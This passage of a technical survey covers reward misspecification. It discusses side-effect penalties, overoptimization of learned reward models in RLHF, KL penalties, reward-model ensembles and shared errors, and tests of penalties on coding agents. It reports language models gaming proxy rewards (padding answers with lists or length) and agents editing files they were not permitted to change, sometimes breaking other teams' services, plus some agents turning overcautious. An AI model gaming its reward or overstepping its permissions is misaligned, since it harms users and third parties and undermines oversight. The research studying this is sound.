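Recent work tries to make missing possibilities easier to add. The robots in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) start from features that the teaching data left undetermined, turn the flawed posterior into a better prior, and ask people about those features. This would help when the robot has a feature but knows too little about it, but not when it has no feature for something, such as a vase. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) goes further by having a language model keep a changing list of possible goals in ordinary language. If the owner mentions a vase, the model can add a goal about it. In three kinds of text-based task, this method performed better than methods that used the conversation only as context, though it used more computation. It still depends on the subject coming up in conversation.

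Another option is to repair the written reward directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first assume that the written reward is right wherever it agrees with people's comparisons, then gradually relax this assumption so that later comparisons can override it. Improving the model of the person is harder. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers have tried both adding detail by hand and learning the model from data. Skalse and Abate cite an earlier proof that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to learn both a person's reward and their way of choosing from the same data.

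### Combining the remedies

The two remedies miss different harms, so an agent can use both. Suppose a robot can take a short route that breaks a vase and earns 10, a route past the bedroom that wakes the owner and earns 9, or a detour that earns 8. The robot's plausible rewards subtract either 0 or 20 for noise, but none includes a term for vases. Its AUP weight is 10, and waking the owner doesn't change its auxiliary values.

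| | Short route | Past the bedroom | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning | 10 | −11 | 8 | Breaks the vase |
| AUP | 6 | 9 | 8 | Wakes the owner |
| Both | 6 | −11 | 8 | Takes the detour |

The robot avoids harm only when it uses both remedies, but it then also avoids anything that either remedy wrongly treats as harmful. Skalse and Abate similarly recommend combining methods that infer rewards with planning methods that allow for a wrong reward, such as relative reachability and AUP. None of the misspecification studies above tested such a combination.

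The task reward can also overwhelm a penalty. In Carey's game, the sign error can make the risky action look better by 53, so the robot would take it unless the penalty was larger. Nayebi avoids this by ranking the AUP term above the task. Nayebi also proves that an agent maximizing a single discounted reward can't meet all five standard conditions for accepting correction in every environment with an off switch and a way to tamper with its reward. This is a reason to keep safety terms separate from the task reward, although the ranking doesn't protect anything the safety terms leave out.

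A designer could instead build the caution into the prior. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the human and the robot share a prior, which they admit is unlikely in practice, and ask whether designers could choose priors that favour deferring to people. For side effects, the equivalent is a broad fallback hypothesis that people may value things the robot has no feature for. Suppose that under this hypothesis each permanent loss of options lowers the reward by 30. If the robot gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.1, breaking the vase lowers the average reward by 3, and even a robot that plans for the average takes the detour.

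Bayesian updating tends to remove such a fallback hypothesis. Because the fallback allows for almost anything, its predictions are vague, and it loses probability to more specific hypotheses even when those are wrong. If the fallback predicted people's routes no better than chance in the carpet example, 100 trips would reduce its odds against the carpet hypothesis by a factor of about 224, and the robot would go back to breaking vases. A lower learning rate would slow this. The designer could also keep the fallback's probability from falling below 0.1, but then the robot would always subtract at least 3 for each permanent loss. That is a side-effect penalty with a minimum size, which the designer has to choose much as for any other penalty.

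## Language-model experiments: reward-model ensembles, KL penalties and side-effect penalties

Researchers who fine-tune language models have tried a rough version of the combination that the misspecification studies did not test. They train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. They also penalize the language model for departing from the original model, which works somewhat like a side-effect penalty.

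### Fine-tuning against a learned reward

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model learns to write answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy reward learned from people's comparisons of answers rather than written by a designer. It is trained only on the answers people compared, but RLHF pushes the language model towards other kinds of answers.

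Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimized against a learned reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. As in a gridworld, they could then check the language model's answers against a true reward that was not used to train it.

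They optimized the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it likes best. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the initial one, these formulas fit the gold score well:

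$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000. More data and larger proxies gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

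Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize, and that the formula for reinforcement learning fits them when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

### The KL penalty

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which changes the objective to

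$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $r$ is the reward model's score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally the language model as it was before this stage. The weight $\beta$ sets the price of departing from the reference model. (In earlier sections $\beta$ stood for a person's reliability, which plays no part here.) The best policy has a simple form, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point:

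$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the solution.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reward model wrongly gives one bad answer a score of 10, while every other answer scores 0. The reference model writes the bad answer with probability 0.0001. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, the bad answer gets a weight of 2.2, while all the other answers together get a weight of about 1. The probability of the bad answer therefore rises to $2.2/3.2 = 0.69$. The language model's KL divergence from the reference model is now 5.7 nats (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural), so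 the penalty is 5.7, which is less than the rise of 6.9 in the average score.

Raising the KL penalty's weight from $\beta = 0.5$ to $\beta = 2$ lowers the bad answer's probability from above 0.9999 to 0.015. But the formula depends only on the score and the reference probability, so a penalty strong enough to suppress the bad answer also suppresses an equally rare answer that deserves its score of 10.

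In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did even less than this example suggests. A model that had moved a given distance from its starting point got the same gold score with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping it early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

Like a side-effect penalty, the KL penalty has a baseline (the reference model), a measure of change and a weight. But KL divergence measures changes in what the model writes, not in the world. Suppose an agent finds a full disk, and the reference model would delete the user's backups half the time. An agent that always deletes them diverges from the reference model by only $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. An agent that tells a harmless joke in an unusual dialect may diverge much more, since every word the reference model was unlikely to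 write adds to the total. A penalty for lost options would penalize deleting the backups but not telling the joke.

The solution also looks like Bayes' theorem, with the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the likelihood. However, it gives a probability distribution over answers, not over reward functions. The formula contains only one reward function, and the model optimizes it as if it were correct, subject to the KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. To represent doubt about the reward, researchers need more than one reward model.

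### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random numbers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining their scores:

$$r_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i r_i, \qquad r_{\min} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{var}} = r_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i \big(r_i - r_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

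The minimum rule is a form of worst-case planning. It can use a different reward model for each answer, just as the step-by-step rule in inverse reward design can use a different reward at each step. The mean rule isn't cautious at all, and Coste and colleagues point out that one ensemble member that scores an answer too highly can still inflate the mean.

In the example, suppose four of five reward models give the bad answer a score of 10 and the fifth gives it −1. The table also includes two other rules researchers have tried, the mean minus one standard deviation and the median.

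| Rule | Combined score | Probability of the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.8 | 0.20 |
| Median | 10 | 0.69 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 3.4 | 0.003 |
| Minimum | −1 | 0.00004 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.9 | 0.00002 |

A low score from just one of the five models is enough for the cautious rules to mark down the bad answer. It also lowers the mean somewhat and leaves the median unchanged. But if all five models give the bad answer a 10, there is no disagreement, so every rule returns 10 and the probability goes back to 0.69.

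Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. They also tried flipping 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-$n$ sampling, five-member ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule showed some when the labels were noisy.

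Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't stop it until Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the KL penalty needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. This is the best evidence that ensembles and KL penalties work better together. The ensemble catches many of the false scores, so the language model can move further from its starting point.

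### Errors that every member shares

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization. Two months later, *Helping or Herding?*, by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues at Google, reported less favourable results. Eisenstein's team used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels, and examined what the trained language models wrote.

One experiment used five pretrained language models that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each was trained on. Each model was the starting point for five reward models, trained with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two reward models with different pretraining were used to pick the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for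 an assistant's replies. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often, so comparing them was less likely to reveal their mistakes.

An ensemble of five differently pretrained reward models did best. In a test that picked the best of many summaries, its choices beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models with the same pretraining and 85.3% for a single model. The gain is modest and requires pretraining five models from scratch.

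Even this ensemble missed some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, although lists appeared in only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and omitted numbers, since a summary with little information contains few mistakes. In each case the ensemble's members had learned the same false rule, so the ensemble rewarded outputs that followed it.

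The analogy between an ensemble and a reward posterior fails here. In inverse reward design, the posterior for the lava weight stays as wide as the prior, because nothing in training bears on it. But when the comparisons leave something undetermined, neural networks still extrapolate, and similar networks tend to extrapolate alike. Their disagreement measures how much their predictions depend on the random seed, which can be far less than the uncertainty the data leave. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work that found ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the data but underestimate it far away. Training moves a language model away from the data, out of the region where the ensemble's estimate is reliable.

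The studies also disagree about the minimum rule. Eisenstein and colleagues found that it did worse overall than the alternatives and that the plain mean was usually at or near the top, although the differences were small. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) prefers the minimum, partly because it is simple. The noisy labels may explain some of the difference. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, each ensemble member probably makes more mistakes that the others don't share, and the minimum protects against those. When the members make the same mistakes, the minimum doesn't help, and it still discards good answers that one member scores low.

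Five large reward models also take a lot of memory and computing time. In the 2024 scalable-ensembling work, the members share one network except for their final layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for a measure of uncertainty that developers can add to a single existing reward model. Such methods save money, but Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that members that share most of a network will probably share most of its errors.

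### When a KL penalty is not enough

Whether a KL penalty can limit the harm from a bad reward model depends on how extreme the reward model's errors get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, with heavy-tailed errors, where very large values are still rare but much more common.

Suppose the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed and the chance that an answer from the reference model scores above $t$ is $1/t^2$. A language model could write answers that score above 10,000 once in a thousand tries and otherwise behave like the reference model. This would raise its average score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference model of only about 0.01 nats. Writing answers that score above a million once in 100,000 tries would raise the average by at least as much, with a divergence of about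 0.00015 nats. If the scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the first change would require a divergence of about 50,000 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet give answers no better than the reference model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a KL penalty works, and true quality can grow without limit as the developer lowers the penalty's weight. Training may not find the bad policies, since other policies also score highly. A developer can also rule them out by capping the reward.

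Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, and both looked light-tailed. They scored tens of thousands of random and generated texts and then searched for texts with unusually high scores. A language model that wrote the best text they found once in 100 tries would diverge from the original model by more than 13 nats and raise its average score by only about 0.02. These results don't show that the reward models' errors are independent of the true reward. A reward model biased toward long answers, for example, makes its errors on particular kinds of text, and Kwa and colleagues think that real errors are probably not independent. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

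Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, introduced the assumption that Liu and colleagues later built on, a correlation of $r$ between the proxy and the true reward under a reference policy. They prove that the true improvement of a new policy, in standard deviations of the true reward, is at least

$$\frac1r\Big(G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where $G$ is the improvement in the proxy, in its own standard deviations, and $\chi^2$ is the measure of departure from the reference policy that Liu and colleagues also use. If $r = 0.6$ and the proxy improves by two standard deviations, the formula guarantees a true improvement only while $\chi^2$ is below 6.25.

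The $\chi^2$ divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy does something the reference policy almost never does. Raising the bad answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.69 gives a KL divergence of 5.7 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of about 4,700. If the penalty is a weight times the square root of $\chi^2$, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose, moving probability $p$ onto the bad answer adds about $10p$ to the expected reward and about $100p$ times the weight to the penalty. With any weight above 0.1, the penalty outweighs the added reward, so the model avoids the bad answer. The penalty is just as large for a good answer that is equally rare under the reference policy.

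Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties on chat answers and in simulators. This table shows the median true reward over five random seeds for chat and for insulin dosing, where the proxy reward overweights the price of insulin.

| Penalty | Chat | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| $\chi^2$ on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| $\chi^2$ on situations and actions | Same as above | −47.6 |
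| No training (reference policy) | 16.37 | −72.6 |

For chat, training without a penalty did serious harm, and both penalties prevented it. Training with the penalties improved only slightly on the reference model, and the difference between KL and $\chi^2$ was smaller than the spread between seeds for KL. The researchers used the true reward to choose the best weight for each penalty, which a developer couldn't do.

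The insulin results matter more for agents. A policy that gives slightly too little insulin at every step takes nearly the same actions as the reference policy, so a penalty on differences in actions stays small even as the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in the situations reached grows with that drift. The two penalties are equivalent when a chatbot answers a single prompt, because its answer ends the episode. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between them to matter once developers train agents over long conversations or with tools. The penalty on situations is closer to a side-effect penalty, since it depends on what happens as well as on what the agent does.

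### Results from 2026

Recent theory says more about how far a model can safely move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large the KL budget $K$ should be when the reward model has learned from $M$ comparisons. In their simplified model, the true scores of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. They prove that the improvement over the reference model is at most

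$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. Moving further than $\log(1+2pM)$ gains nothing, because the data contain no information about where else to move.

Because of the logarithm, extra data adds very little to the useful budget. Leaving constants aside, doubling the budget requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 300,000 to 90 billion, and makes the improvement only about 1.4 times as large. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Their model assumes that answers nobody has compared are, on average, as good as the reference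 model's. A developer can therefore use it to decide when to stop, but not to predict how bad the answers might be past that point.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that, for the best policy under a KL penalty, the average score rises by exactly $\beta$ times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. In the example with the bad answer, the divergences are 5.71 and 1.16, so the average score rises by about 6.9. The loss from optimizing a proxy instead of the true reward grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with $1/\beta$, which is why a single error of 10 could take over the model's output at $\beta = 1$.

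They also prove that a large enough ensemble does as well as the true reward if its members' errors average out to zero, but that adding members doesn't remove an error they share. Eisenstein and colleagues had seen this in practice. Developers can therefore add members to reduce random mistakes, but they need different data, different pretraining or a person's judgment to find a shared one.

Liu and colleagues compared an ensemble with their own worst-case method, using a reward model with 70 million parameters as the proxy and one with 8 billion as the true reward. The ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the reference model, and its worst-case score was lower than their method's. The worst-case comparison favours their method because it was trained to maximize that score, but this doesn't affect the ensemble's small gain in true reward.

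The KL penalty remains standard in the research literature. Aouad and colleagues describe a limit on divergence from a reference model as a "consensus recipe", and Monteiro Paes and colleagues list maximizing reward under a KL constraint among the most common approaches. Both papers study the method rather than laboratories' practices, so they don't show how many developers still include a KL term when they train their products.

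### Penalties on language-model agents

A language-model agent can cause side effects by editing files, sending emails or deleting data. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty on two agents that share a code repository. The agents have separate tasks, and each can edit only the files it owns. An agent must ask a reviewer for any other change. After two tasks the reviewer stops responding, so an agent that needs a change in the other's file is stuck.

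The other agent often makes the change anyway, although nobody told it to help and it gains nothing. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favor. In "trap" tasks, the obvious way to do the favor breaks a service that belongs to a third team with no agent present, but there is always a safe way. For example, an agent needs ten-character product codes, and a shared function produces eight-character ones. The function's owner can change it for everybody, which breaks the other services, or add an optional setting that leaves them unaffected.

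In the penalty condition, agents were told in their instructions that they would lose 10 points for each absent team's test that failed, the same number they earned for passing one of their own tests. They also saw a running record of their losses. In two other conditions, agents faced no penalty but received a damage report after each task. One version of the report listed the failed tests and the files responsible, and the other also identified the exact change that caused each failure. Each condition covered 200 trap tasks in 20 runs with one model, GPT-6 Luna. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

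| Condition | Tasks with a favor | Harmful favors | Share of favors that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or report | 155 (77.5%) | 68 | 43.9% |
| Penalty | 141 (70.5%) | 34 | 24.1% |
| Report of failed tests and files | 165 (82.5%) | 42 | 25.5% |
| Report with the exact cause | 174 (87.0%) | 36 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favors, from 68 to 34. Harmless favors rose from 87 to 107, so the agents did only 14 fewer favors in total. Most of the improvement came from agents finding safer ways to help. In the product-code task, for example, the penalized owner added the optional setting. But some agents became too cautious. Without the penalty, one owner made a harmless change to how long a service keeps its logs. With the penalty, it only endorsed the proposal and left the change to the absent reviewer.

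The penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Penalized agents also learned from the running record that they had done damage, and agents that received only a report improved about as much while doing more favors. The experiment has no condition with a penalty and no record, so it can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the information. Each condition has only 20 runs, and agents remember earlier tasks within a run, so the differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance.

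This penalty is much easier to get right than AUP because it penalizes failures in tests that somebody has already written for the absent teams. It doesn't protect anything the tests leave out. The agents read about the penalty in their instructions and weren't trained on it, so the result shows how a capable model responds to a stated rule. Other models may respond differently. Even without a penalty, the share of harmful favors in the main experiment ranged from 0% to 75% across four models.

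Simpler changes had larger effects on the number of favors. When Choudhury and colleagues told the agents to change only what their own tasks required, the favors stopped, but the agents that needed help couldn't finish. When the reviewer stayed available throughout, the favors also stopped, and the share of these agents that finished rose from 54% to 93%. That test had only 10 runs, but it suggests that agents often overstep because the permitted way to finish their task is unavailable.

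Choudhury and colleagues tried only one size of penalty. Overman and Bayati instead raise their penalty's weight after a violation and lower it otherwise, so that the violation rate settles near a level the user has chosen.

Developers can also train the model to be cautious. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels every tool according to whether it only reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible, because the recipients will have read it. The agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action, and a program checks this by replaying the agent's actions.

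Training on good examples raised the share of familiar tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model completed from 53% to 99%. In an online shop whose tools it had never seen, the share rose from 74% to 83%. Kovalenko and Redchych then trained models to avoid specific bad tool calls, such as deleting something without asking. On unfamiliar tasks, this improved results no more than further training on good examples did.

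The habit of asking first also carried over only partly to the shop. The models hadn't seen the labels, so they had learned to ask before using particular tools, and much of the habit disappeared when the tool names changed. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. Larger models may generalize better than these small ones. But the result resembles the shared errors of reward models, because training against known mistakes made the agents careful in situations like the training examples and much less careful with an unfamiliar button that cancels an order.
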